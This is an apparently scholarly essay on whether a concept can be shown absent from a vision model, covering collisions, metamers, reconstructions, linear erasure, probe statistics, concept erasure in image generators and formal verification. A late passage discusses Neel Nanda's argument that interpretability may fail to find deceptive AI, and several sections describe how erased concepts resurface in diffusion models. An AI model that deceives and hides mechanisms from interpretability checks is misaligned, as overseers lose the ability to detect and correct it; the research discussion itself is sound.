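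The strongest result is a collision, in which two images that differ in a concept produce exactly the same activations at some layer. Let f be the network up to that layer and g any reader. If f(x) = f(y), then

g(f(x)) = g(f(y)),

because g receives the same input both times. If x shows a dog facing left and y shows it facing right, no reader of that layer can tell which way the dog faces in these two pictures, however large the reader is and however long it trains.

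The argument fails if the reader has another source of information about the image, such as a connection that bypasses the layer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) therefore searched for near-collisions only at stages where all branches of a network meet. For the same reason, a collision in CLIP's summary vector would not limit LLaVA, which takes the patch activations as input.

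Earlier layers may also keep what a later one loses. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports accuracy at every layer of several vision transformers. On some of the tasks, early and middle layers did consistently well, but most models lost the signal towards the final layers. (The researchers averaged each layer's patches, which can itself hide information.)

Some different images must have exactly the same CLIP embedding, because there are far more possible images than possible embeddings. CLIP ViT-L/14 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. That is 150,528 values, or about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits per value. Its embedding has 768 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 32 bits per number. But almost all possible images look like random noise, so we can't tell from this count whether any two photographs that differ in a nameable concept share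 an embedding.

For language models, some proofs go in the opposite direction. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that models of the usual design almost surely give any two different prompts different final activations. The difference between two prompts' activations varies smoothly with the weights and is nonzero for some weights, so the weights that make it exactly zero have zero volume among all possible weights. Random initial weights therefore almost surely miss them, and training doesn't lead into them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a similar result for each layer of a transformer with random weights, as long as the possible inputs can be numbered one by one. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) proves that, at any given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same activations whatever the weights are, or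 almost no choice of weights gives two different prompts the same activations.

These proofs concern text, but a fixed collection of photographs is also finite, so a smooth vision transformer that computed with perfect precision would presumably give each photograph its own embedding too. The count above still holds because real computers round their numbers. Networks that replace negative values with zero can produce exact collisions even without rounding, since a neuron's weighted sums of −1 and −4 both become 0. Still, a search for collisions between ordinary photographs will probably find only near-collisions.

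### Why nearly equal activations prove less

Suppose two images have the activations (3, 0.001) and (3, −0.001). The cosine similarity of these activations is 0.9999998, but a readout that multiplies the second number by 1,000 gives 1 for the first image and −1 for the second.

Amplification works for images in general only if little else affects that second number. If unrelated changes, such as lighting, move it by 0.5 from image to image, the reader amplifies those too, and the difference of 0.002 is too small to pick out among them. So whether a near-collision matters depends on how much the activations vary for other reasons, which can't be measured from a single pair of images.

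A near-collision does rule out readers that aren't sensitive enough. If a reader's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then

|g(u) − g(v)| ≤ L ‖u − v‖.

For CLIP's caption scores, L is 1 when all embeddings have length 1. Two images with a cosine similarity of 0.9999 are 0.014 apart, so their scores for any caption differ by at most 0.014. CLIP multiplies scores by 100, which raises this limit to 1.4, enough to change a caption's odds by a factor of about four if the other captions' scores stay the same. The embeddings of the CLIP-blind pairs in *Eyes Wide Shut?* can be 0.32 apart, which gives a limit of 32 after multiplication, so CLIP's scores could still distinguish the images easily.

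### Images built to collide

Instead of searching a collection for similar pairs, researchers can construct an image whose activations match those of a given photograph. Feather and colleagues call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. They made and tested metamers as follows:

1. Run a photograph through the network and record the activations at one stage.
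2. Start a second image as random noise.
3. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the pixels step by step to bring the second image's activations closer to the recorded ones.
4. Accept the image only if its activations match far better than those of randomly paired photographs, on three different measures, and the model assigns it to the same class as the original.
5. Ask people to sort the accepted images into 16 categories, where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

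Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs. Those from late stages mostly looked like noise. People's accuracy on these late-stage metamers fell almost to chance for ten object-recognition networks, five of which had been trained on larger datasets than the rest. The networks still recognised the metamers as well as the originals. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

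These networks put the noise and the photograph in the same class, so it would be wrong to conclude that they lack the concept "dog". On these inputs, their late activations hardly differ between a visible dog and a particular pattern of noise. In Räz's terms, the extension of the network's concept includes things that no person would call a dog.

Most of these confusions are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the others, which generally failed to recognise those from late stages of a standard network. The metamers that other networks recognised were also the ones that people recognised. Training a network on images altered to fool it made its metamers more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generated images that matched the activations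 of several networks at once. With convolutional networks, these images could look natural and be recognisable even for late layers, but with standard transformers they were neither, although the transformers shared a design.

Metamers are near-collisions because the search stops at a close match. The correlations between the two sets of activations were generally close to 1, and people did no better on the less exact matches, so poor matching doesn't explain the result. But a sufficiently sensitive readout of the activations might still distinguish a metamer from its original.

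The search also finds only some of the images that a network confuses. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search that instead rewards distance from the original photograph in a layer's activations. The resulting images were much further from the original than metamers are at every layer tested, and further than natural images typically are from each other. A network may therefore be able to ignore a concept that survives in every metamer.

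Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, started from photographs instead of noise and adjusted each one until its embedding nearly matched that of an unrelated photograph. They worked with CLIP and with ImageBind, a model built on CLIP that also embeds other kinds of input. The altered photographs looked unchanged, and the pixel differences became visible only when multiplied by 50. Yet ImageBind gave each altered photograph the same class as the one whose embedding it matched.

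Part of the explanation is that the input has so many more numbers than the output. For a small change Δ to the pixels of an image x,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + JΔ,

where J is a table of how strongly each output number responds to each pixel value. For CLIP ViT-L/14, J has 768 rows and 150,528 columns, so there are at least 149,760 independent ways to change the pixels that leave the embedding the same, to a first approximation. In some of the remaining directions, a tiny change moves the embedding a long way, and these are the directions that the search exploits.

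Such pairs show that CLIP's embedding does not separate two kinds of object on every possible input. They are poor evidence about ordinary photographs, because the photographs had clearly different embeddings before they were altered.

### Reconstructing an image from its embedding

Reconstruction is an attempt to recover the picture from its embedding. If the embedding encodes which way a dog faces, a good decoder should reproduce it correctly.

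The best-known decoder for CLIP is unCLIP, a diffusion model trained to generate images from CLIP embeddings. It starts from random noise, so it can produce many images from one embedding. Details that vary among these images did not come from the embedding. In examples from *un²CLIP*, images regenerated from the original CLIP's embeddings lost one subject's orientation and another's position. *un²CLIP* then froze the generator and trained the encoder to make reconstructions more accurate, after which the images showed both correctly.

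A detail missing from the reconstruction may still be in the embedding. Let H(x | E(x)) be the uncertainty that remains about an image x once its embedding E(x) is known. If a generator assigns the image the probability p(x | E(x)), then on average

−log p(x | E(x)) ≥ H(x | E(x)),

and the two sides are equal only for a perfect generator. The error of an actual decoder can therefore only overstate how much is missing. *Readout Representation* (2025) contains an extreme case. The researchers reconstructed images from various layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 by optimising a small image-generating network, and the result was often a single uniform colour. Since this happened across layers, including layers where CLIP has barely begun to process the picture, the method is the likely culprit.

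Comparing two encoders under the same procedure reduces this problem, because the decoder's weaknesses should affect both reconstructions alike if it suits both encoders equally well. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compares SigLIP and SigLIP2, which it describes as differing only in their training objective. SigLIP2's training includes tasks on the images themselves as well as caption matching, and its activations retained significantly more information about the image.

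A better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee better answers. In un²CLIP, training the generator along with the encoder reduced the reconstruction error slightly further, from 0.3378 to 0.3376, but also reduced the score on CLIP-blind pairs from 32.6% to 27.4%. un²CLIP suggests that the encoder had drifted away from the embedding space that CLIP's text encoder uses. Even with the generator frozen, the improved version of OpenAI's ViT-L-14 solved none of the 15 pairs on orientation and direction, whereas the original had solved two. The sample is small, but the result is odd for a method whose pictures show improved orientation. It fits the earlier evidence that an embedding can hold a detail that caption matching doesn't use.

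Reconstructions can also make an embedding seem to contain information it lacks, because a generator fills in missing details. For example, it has to draw a dog facing some direction. If 70% of the dogs in its training photographs face left and it always draws them that way, it will be right on about 70% of similar test images without getting any information about direction from the embedding. Reconstructing each photograph and its mirror image would expose this, since the two drawn dogs should face opposite ways if the embedding encodes direction.

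Neuroscientists have run into the same problem when reconstructing what people saw from their brain activity, often by predicting CLIP features and passing them to a diffusion model. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that the diffusion models in two such methods could not faithfully recover the original images from the images' own latent features, although the output looked convincing. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes how the choice of measure can hide this failure. Images reconstructed from the predicted CLIP features alone differed substantially from the originals. Researchers could still tell which of two originals a reconstruction matched about 75% of the time when they compared images in CLIP's own feature space, but their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance when they used pixel correlation.

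*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends testing a generator by giving it the true features of an image and checking whether it reproduces that image. This test also works for vision models. Text-guided generators returned pictures with a similar meaning but a different appearance, while methods that search for an image with matching features passed.

Even a reconstruction that fits all the available evidence may be false. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) trained a decoder to sharpen low-resolution pictures of digits, using data with no 1s, 3s or 4s. Given pictures of the missing digits, the decoder produced false reconstructions. The researchers confirmed that such a reconstruction can match the input to within the allowed noise when it is reduced to low resolution again. The corresponding check for CLIP would be to embed the reconstruction again. If its embedding nearly equals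 the original's but the dog now faces the other way, the decoder has found a near-collision, which is better evidence than the reconstruction alone.

### When every linear probe must fail

Collisions concern particular images. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves a theorem about a whole distribution of images, but only for linear probes. Linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

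"Beat" here refers to any convex loss, a class that includes the log loss used to train most probes. For a concept that is present or absent, let μ₁ be the average activation of the images that have it and μ₀ the average of those that don't. A linear probe gives each image the score c + w · x, where x is now its activations. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose μ₁ = μ₀. The average score is then the same number in both groups. For a convex loss, the average loss of many different scores is at least the loss of their average (Jensen's inequality). A constant guess that always outputs the average score therefore does at least as well as the probe.
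2. Suppose μ₁ ≠ μ₀, and let p be the share of images with the concept. Start from the best constant guess, p, and give the probe the small weights w = ε(μ₁ − μ₀). To a first approximation, its log loss falls by εp(1 − p)‖μ₁ − μ₀‖². Some linear probe therefore beats every constant guess.

In the exclusive-or example, linear probes gained nothing because both groups had the same average, (0.5, 0.5). Two groups can have the same average even when they lie far apart. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations a and b. Images without the concept have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often. Images with the concept have (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), equally often, and the two groups are the same size. Both averages are (0, 0), so no linear probe can get a log loss below 1 bit. But a probe that computes a² + b² gets 1 for every image without the concept and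 9 for every image with it, so a threshold of 5 classifies them all correctly.

As with the exclusive-or, a linear probe can still get 75% of the answers right, here by answering "present" when a + b exceeds 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

Belrose and colleagues proved the theorem in order to erase concepts. If the activations vary equally in all directions, their method for a two-valued concept is

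r(x) = x − ((x − μ) · d) d,

where μ is the overall average and d is a vector of length 1 that points from μ₀ to μ₁. It removes the one direction in which the averages differ. In general, the method first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, applies this step and then undoes the rescaling. Among all edits of this linear type that make the averages equal, it changes the activations least. In one test on a language model, erasing 18 parts of speech cost 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of an older method cost 360 and still left some of the information available to a linear classifier.

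After the method erases an attribute from a vision model's activations, a nonlinear network can still detect it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) erased attributes of faces from the activations of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. It measured how often a probe ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the images used to fit the erasure, linear probes scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, they scored between 0.538 and 0.554, because averages that match in one sample match only approximately in another. A small nonlinear network scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on new images.

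Equal averages over a whole collection can also hide differences within parts of it. In a set of chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose that, among images with the same diagnosis, the tube made no difference to the average activation. Call the two averages m₁ (collapsed lung) and m₀ (no collapsed lung). The overall averages with and without a tube would then differ by

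(0.88 − 0.11)(m₁ − m₀),

which isn't zero unless the diagnosis has also vanished from the averages. An erasure that makes the overall averages equal but preserves the diagnosis must therefore leave the tube readable among images with the same diagnosis. A linear probe that also received the diagnosis scored 0.606 on such comparisons after the erasure, down from 0.822 before it. The best probe, which could be nonlinear, scored 0.771.

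No comparably simple condition covers nonlinear probes. All of them fail if the activations have exactly the same distribution with and without the concept, but nobody can confirm that from a sample of images. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can block every nonlinear probe and leave the rest of the information intact, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. They point out that in the worst case the activations could hold a concept in an encrypted form that no feasible probe could read.

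### What one failed probe can bound

Most claims that a concept is absent rest on a trained probe that did poorly. *Substance or Style* (2023), which used probes to detect alterations such as blurring from image embeddings, states the usual inference: "Any errors from the probe indicate a lack of information in the embedding." The encrypted case and the two rings of points above are counterexamples to this inference. A failed probe supports only a statistical bound on its own accuracy.

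Suppose a probe classifies 50% of 1,000 test images correctly, and half of the 1,000 images show the concept. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, so the 95% interval for the probe's true accuracy is 0.5 ± 1.96 × 0.0158, or about 46.9% to 53.1%. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side requires about 9,600 images, and narrowing it to a tenth of a point requires about 960,000. These figures assume that the test images are independent. Several photographs of the same street corner provide less information than the same number of photographs from different places.

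A probe whose accuracy falls inside that interval may still recognise the concept in some images. If it recognises the concept perfectly in 2% of images and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 50% = 51%. With 1,000 test images, that would be hard to distinguish from guessing. A researcher who suspects such a subgroup has to test it separately, with enough images from it.

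The interval also applies only to the trained probe and to images like those in the test. Showing that a concept is absent requires an upper limit on what any probe in the family could extract. The theorem about averages gives such a limit for linear probes, but it requires the true averages, which a sample of images can only estimate. With 768 neurons and a few thousand images, the estimates will differ somewhat from each other even if the true averages are equal.

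The table lists what each result rules out, starting with the strongest.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two images have identical activations at a layer | Any reader of that layer alone that tells these two images apart | Other images, earlier layers, and readers with a second source |
| The average activation is the same with and without the concept | Any linear probe with a lower convex loss than a constant guess, on that distribution | Nonlinear probes, accuracy above chance, subgroups and new data |
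| Two images have nearly identical activations | Readers too insensitive to register the difference | Readers that amplify it |
| An image built to match a photograph looks entirely different | The claim that the layer clearly separates the two kinds of image on every input | Ordinary photographs, and readers that amplify the remaining difference |
| A reconstruction gets a detail wrong | That this decoder reliably recovers the detail from this layer | Better decoders, and probes trained for that detail |
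| A trained probe gets 50% of 1,000 balanced test images right | True accuracy above about 53% for this probe on such images, with 95% confidence | Other probes, other kinds of image, and rare cases in which this probe works |

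## Why absence from the weights is harder to show

Researchers record activations only for the images they choose, but the weights determine the activations for every possible image. A concept in the weights can therefore go unnoticed because no test image activated it.

Suppose a neuron's activation is max(0, s − 10), where s is a weighted sum that is large only for pictures of a herring gull seen from below. If s stays under 10 for every test image, the activation is always zero. A network without this neuron would behave identically on those images, so no probe or other test using only those images could distinguish the two networks, but a single photograph with s = 12 could. Reading the weights would show that the neuron exists, but a researcher would still have to work out which images make s large.

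### A claim about every input

If the weights lack a concept, then for every pair of images x and x′ that differ only in that concept, and for every allowed reader g,

g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)),

where f is the network up to the layer that g reads. The claim has to limit the readers for the same reason that a definition of information has to limit the probes. One pair and one reader that break the equation refute the claim, but a search covers only the pairs and readers that somebody tried.

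Nobody could test a network on every possible image, since there are about 10^362,500 at 224 by 224 pixels alone. To conclude anything about the untested images, researchers need an assumption that connects them to the tested ones.

Random sampling can put an upper limit on how often a concept has an effect. If a concept has no effect in n images drawn at random from a collection, then with 95% confidence it has an effect in fewer than about 3/n of the images in that collection, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 0.05. For a sample of 10,000 images, the limit is 0.03%. In a collection of a billion images, the concept could still have an effect in as many as 300,000. The limit doesn't apply to other collections.

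The weights sometimes allow a proof that a concept is absent. Suppose the first layer gives red, green and blue the same weight at every position. Its activations then depend only on the sum of the three values, so a pure red dot (1, 0, 0) and a pure blue dot (0, 0, 1) produce identical activations in that layer and all later ones. The network therefore cannot distinguish these two colours in any image. This proof works because "red" has a simple definition in terms of pixel values, which "dog" lacks.

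### Image generators with a concept removed

Concept erasure is a useful test case because researchers know the concept was in the weights to begin with. An erasure method alters a text-to-image model so that it stops drawing one concept, such as cats, but still draws everything else.

Some erasure methods don't even fully stop ordinary prompts from producing the erased concept. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested everyday classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The unedited model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, produced the requested class in 96% of images. After erasure, ordinary prompts still produced the erased class in 15% to 26% of images, depending on the method, and for cars the range was 44% to 59%. Other kinds of input raised the rate above 50% for many classes.

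A model that no longer draws the concept when asked is harder to interpret. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) concluded that earlier methods did not truly erase concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two effects an edit can have. Avoidance steers the model away from the concept but leaves its knowledge of the concept intact, while removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely however the model is guided.

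Researchers applied seven erasure methods to three painters' styles and ten kinds of object, including churches and golf balls. With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in at most 4.4% of images. In the most revealing test, the figure ranged from 0.6% to 71.2%. For one method, it was 7% in one test and 58% in another, so a good result in a single test did not reliably predict the results of the others.

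The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% to 60% of their images, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four. A missing church is weaker evidence that an edit removed churches if the model has also become worse at drawing other things. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an extreme case. One method erased its targets 100% of the time, but the average CLIP score, which the paper uses to measure general image generation, fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Another method erased them 96.83% of the time and lowered the score only to 24.57.

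In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether intervening on an edited model's activations, without changing its weights or prompts, would bring the erased concept back. According to an automatic detector, the intervention restored objects such as cats and bicycles in 21 of 23 combinations of concept and erasure method. It restored painters' styles in only 5 of 19 combinations, and all 5 involved Seurat.

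The low figure for styles doesn't show that the styles were gone, because a different intervention in the same study brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the main intervention had largely failed to recover.

The high figure for objects also calls for caution, because Shi and colleagues tried two configurations on the same test scenes and counted the better result, and the detector sometimes accepted cat fur without a cat. In a new run with the procedure fixed in advance, cats returned in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 under a random intervention. This difference of about 15 points fell short of the 20 points they had previously required. But in a separate sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

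Even if the edited model generated a perfect image of a cat, the image would not show whether the information came from the model's weights or from the intervention. The intervention used information from the original model and could produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it, so Shi and colleagues leave open how much the edited model had retained. A model trained without cats would be the natural control. If the same intervention made that model generate cats, the intervention must have supplied much of the information.

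### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal

Ordinary prompts can also fail to reveal an ability that nobody has tried to remove. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on simple pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. At many points during training, they tested whether the models could generate small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

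With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. When the researchers either exaggerated the colour in the prompt or shifted the model's internal representation towards "blue", all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. A tester who relied on ordinary prompts at 7,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

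Neither technique worked much before 6,000 steps. If the exaggerated prompt had itself provided the ability, it should have worked earlier too. This kind of control is hard to get in erasure studies. After 6,000 steps, training seems mainly to connect prompts with an ability that already exists. When Park and colleagues replaced the prompt-processing part of earlier versions with the one from a finished model that responded to ordinary prompts, versions from about step 6,000 onward could draw small blue circles.

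Incomplete captions made the gap worse. In another experiment, the researchers removed the word "red" from half of the captions for red triangles and then asked the model for blue triangles. Ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 training steps, although exaggerated prompts had succeeded in all five after about 1,000. The researchers also trained a model on photographs of faces that included no women with hats. Ordinary prompts never reliably produced a picture of a woman with a hat in two million steps, but an intervention on the model's internal representation did.

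These models were small, and most of the images were artificial. The training data also left out a combination of concepts rather than a whole concept, since it included blue objects and small objects but no small blue ones. The results show that failed prompts are poor evidence of absence, but they don't show how often large image generators have abilities that prompts fail to elicit.

### Leaving a concept out of training

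Researchers can keep a concept out of a model by removing every example of it from the data before training. This is more convincing than erasure, but only if the removal is complete. Deleting every image whose caption mentions zebras still leaves zebras that captions don't mention, such as one in the background of a safari photograph.

Checking a sample by hand reveals little about a rare concept. If a researcher inspects 3,000 random images from a filtered collection of 400 million and finds no zebra, up to 0.1% of the collection, or 400,000 images, could still show one (the 95% upper limit). Ranking the collection with a zebra detector and inspecting the highest-scoring images is more efficient, but it misses zebras that the detector doesn't recognise. Each component of the model also needs its own check. In the 2026 experiment that withheld pizzas and umbrellas, the image encoder had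 already learned to classify them, so only their link to words was missing.

Related concepts are another source of leakage. A model that has seen horses and striped shirts has most of what it needs to represent a zebra, just as Park and colleagues' models could combine "small" with "blue". To measure this, one could train a series of models, the first without zebras, the second without zebras or horses, and the third without zebras, horses or striped things. If a probe for zebras gets steadily worse along the series, much of what it detected in the first model came from the related concepts.

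A probe may recover a concept even from a model that never saw it, as happened with letters in the untrained AlexNet. Holding a concept out of training rules out examples of that concept as the source of the model's knowledge. This method is mainly useful as a control for other tests, because it produces a model whose training history is known.

### The relearning test

The relearning test uses such a control. Researchers train the model under suspicion on examples of the concept and count how many it needs to reach a chosen accuracy. They do the same with a matched model that never saw the concept, and compare the two:

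R = examples the suspect model needs / examples the matched model needs.

A ratio near 1 suggests that the suspect model started with no advantage, while a much lower ratio suggests that its weights still held something useful. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for making models forget training data, describes a similar index based on the number of passes through the data.

In an example with invented numbers, a matched model needs 400 labelled photographs to recognise zebras with 90% accuracy, and a model from which someone has erased the concept of zebras needs 100. The ratio of 0.25 seems to show that a good deal of information about zebras survived the erasure.

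Related knowledge also speeds up learning. If the erased model had been trained on many pictures of horses and the matched model on few, the erased model might learn zebras quickly because it already represents horses. A better control would have the same architecture and training data as the erased model, except for the zebras. If that control needs 120 photographs, the ratio rises to 0.83. If repeated runs of the control need anywhere from 90 to 150, the erased model's 100 is within normal variation.

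Work on language models suggests two ways to reduce this problem. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had been altered to forget and tested them on others, since learning the year of one event doesn't teach a model the year of another. For facts from the models' original training, the altered models reached more than 88% of the accuracy of unaltered models retrained the same way, so most of the information had apparently been hidden, not removed.

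The other approach is to retrain the model on material that couldn't have taught it the concept. *BLUR* (2025) reports that further training brought back some of the removed material even when the new text was barely related to it, and that more closely related text brought back more. If a vision model recognised zebras again after further training on pictures of boats, it could hardly have learned what a zebra looks like from those pictures. However, the language-model scores measured overlap with the original answers, so part of the improvement may come from the model regaining ordinary fluency.

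Slow relearning is also ambiguous evidence that information is absent. *UNO* (2025) compared altered image generators with control models retrained without the forgotten data. Every altered model recovered more of the forgotten class than the control did on photographs of faces, but less on handwritten digits. A model can't contain less information about a class than one that was never trained on it, so something else must have hindered relearning on the digits. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning an explicit aim for image classifiers, so a long delay under such a method is weaker evidence that the information is gone.

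### What formal verification covers

All these tests sample inputs. Formal verification instead proves a statement about every input in a specified range. A common method calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take, layer by layer. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then a neuron that computes h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0.1 and 0.5. An output of 0.8 − h is therefore at least 0.3 for all these inputs.

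The bounds become looser in deeper networks. If a second neuron computes the same value as h, the difference between the two is always zero, but a method that treats them as independent only gives bounds of −0.4 and 0.4. Verification tools tighten the bounds by tracking how values depend on each other, or by splitting the range into smaller pieces and repeating the calculation, which can take a long time.

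*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tasks from an annual competition, which uses two vision transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. CLIP ViT-L/14 has about 6,000 times as many. Each task starts from a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and lets each of its 3,072 colour values change by up to 1/255, or one brightness step. The verification tool has 100 seconds to prove that the predicted class stays the same for all such changes, or to find an exception. A simple method could already verify some pictures, which the designers left out, so guarantees of this kind are achievable for small transformers.

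The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values, but only 18 tasks used it. The organisers asked the tools to attempt these tasks, but that is not evidence that any tool succeeded.

A range of one brightness step contains up to 3^3,072, or about 10^1,466, different pictures, far more than anyone could test one by one. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^7,398 possible pictures of that size. The pictures in the range all look like the original, so a guarantee about them doesn't cover another photograph of the same dog.

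Another set of tasks comes closer to a concept. It joins a generator, which draws a vehicle at a requested distance, to a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. The inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance as all five inputs vary within a small range. Researchers could use the same design to prove absence. They would vary only the concept and try to prove that a layer's activations stay the same, whatever the surroundings. The proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw, and would hold only to the extent that the generator changes the concept and nothing else.

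### Whether anyone can certify absence

This kind of verification is still far from handling a concept such as "dog" in a model the size of CLIP, so claims about the weights of such models rest on testing the network and trying to understand it. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that attempts to understand a network will not provide a guarantee either. His post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, is about deception by advanced AI systems, but the argument applies to any concept. Researchers can find evidence that a mechanism exists, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it, because concepts can be spread over many neurons and dictionaries of features are incomplete. Nanda also doubts that anyone can say how much of a model must be understood, whether 90% or 99.99%, before the unexplained part stops mattering.

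One commenter on the post suggested discarding the unexplained part of a model. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that portion, and the remaining 0.1% would have no effect. Another commenter objected that explanations so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they address. Nanda added that an apparent explanation can include unexplained information, for example in the exact values of a dictionary's features.

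Several negative tests can justify high confidence that a concept is absent, though not certainty, if the tests miss concepts for different reasons. Suppose a concept has a 50% chance of being present, and each of three tests misses a present concept 30% of the time and never reports an absent one. If the misses are independent, all three tests miss a present concept with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Three negative results then lower the chance that the concept is present from 50% to 0.027 / 1.027, or about 2.6%. One negative result would lower it only to 23%.

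Several negative results are stronger evidence of absence when the tests don't share the same blind spots. An output test, a probe and a search for neurons will all miss the gull seen from below if they use the same photographs and none includes that view. Suppose all the tests miss the same 10% of present concepts for a shared reason like this. If presence and absence were equally likely at the start, the probability of presence can't fall below 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, however many tests come back negative. More tests of the same sort can't lower this limit, but new images or a relearning test might.

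Nanda would probably accept much of this, since he recommends combining imperfect methods with uncorrelated errors. The reply is right that absence can become very probable without a proof, but that probability is only as reliable as the estimate of how often all the tests miss the same concept. Researchers could estimate this by training models that have seen a concept only in unusual settings, running every test on each model, and counting how many concepts all the tests miss. Running the tests on models trained without the concept would show how often they falsely detect it. Miss rates from small, purpose-built models may still not hold for a model like CLIP, where nobody chose which concepts to hide.
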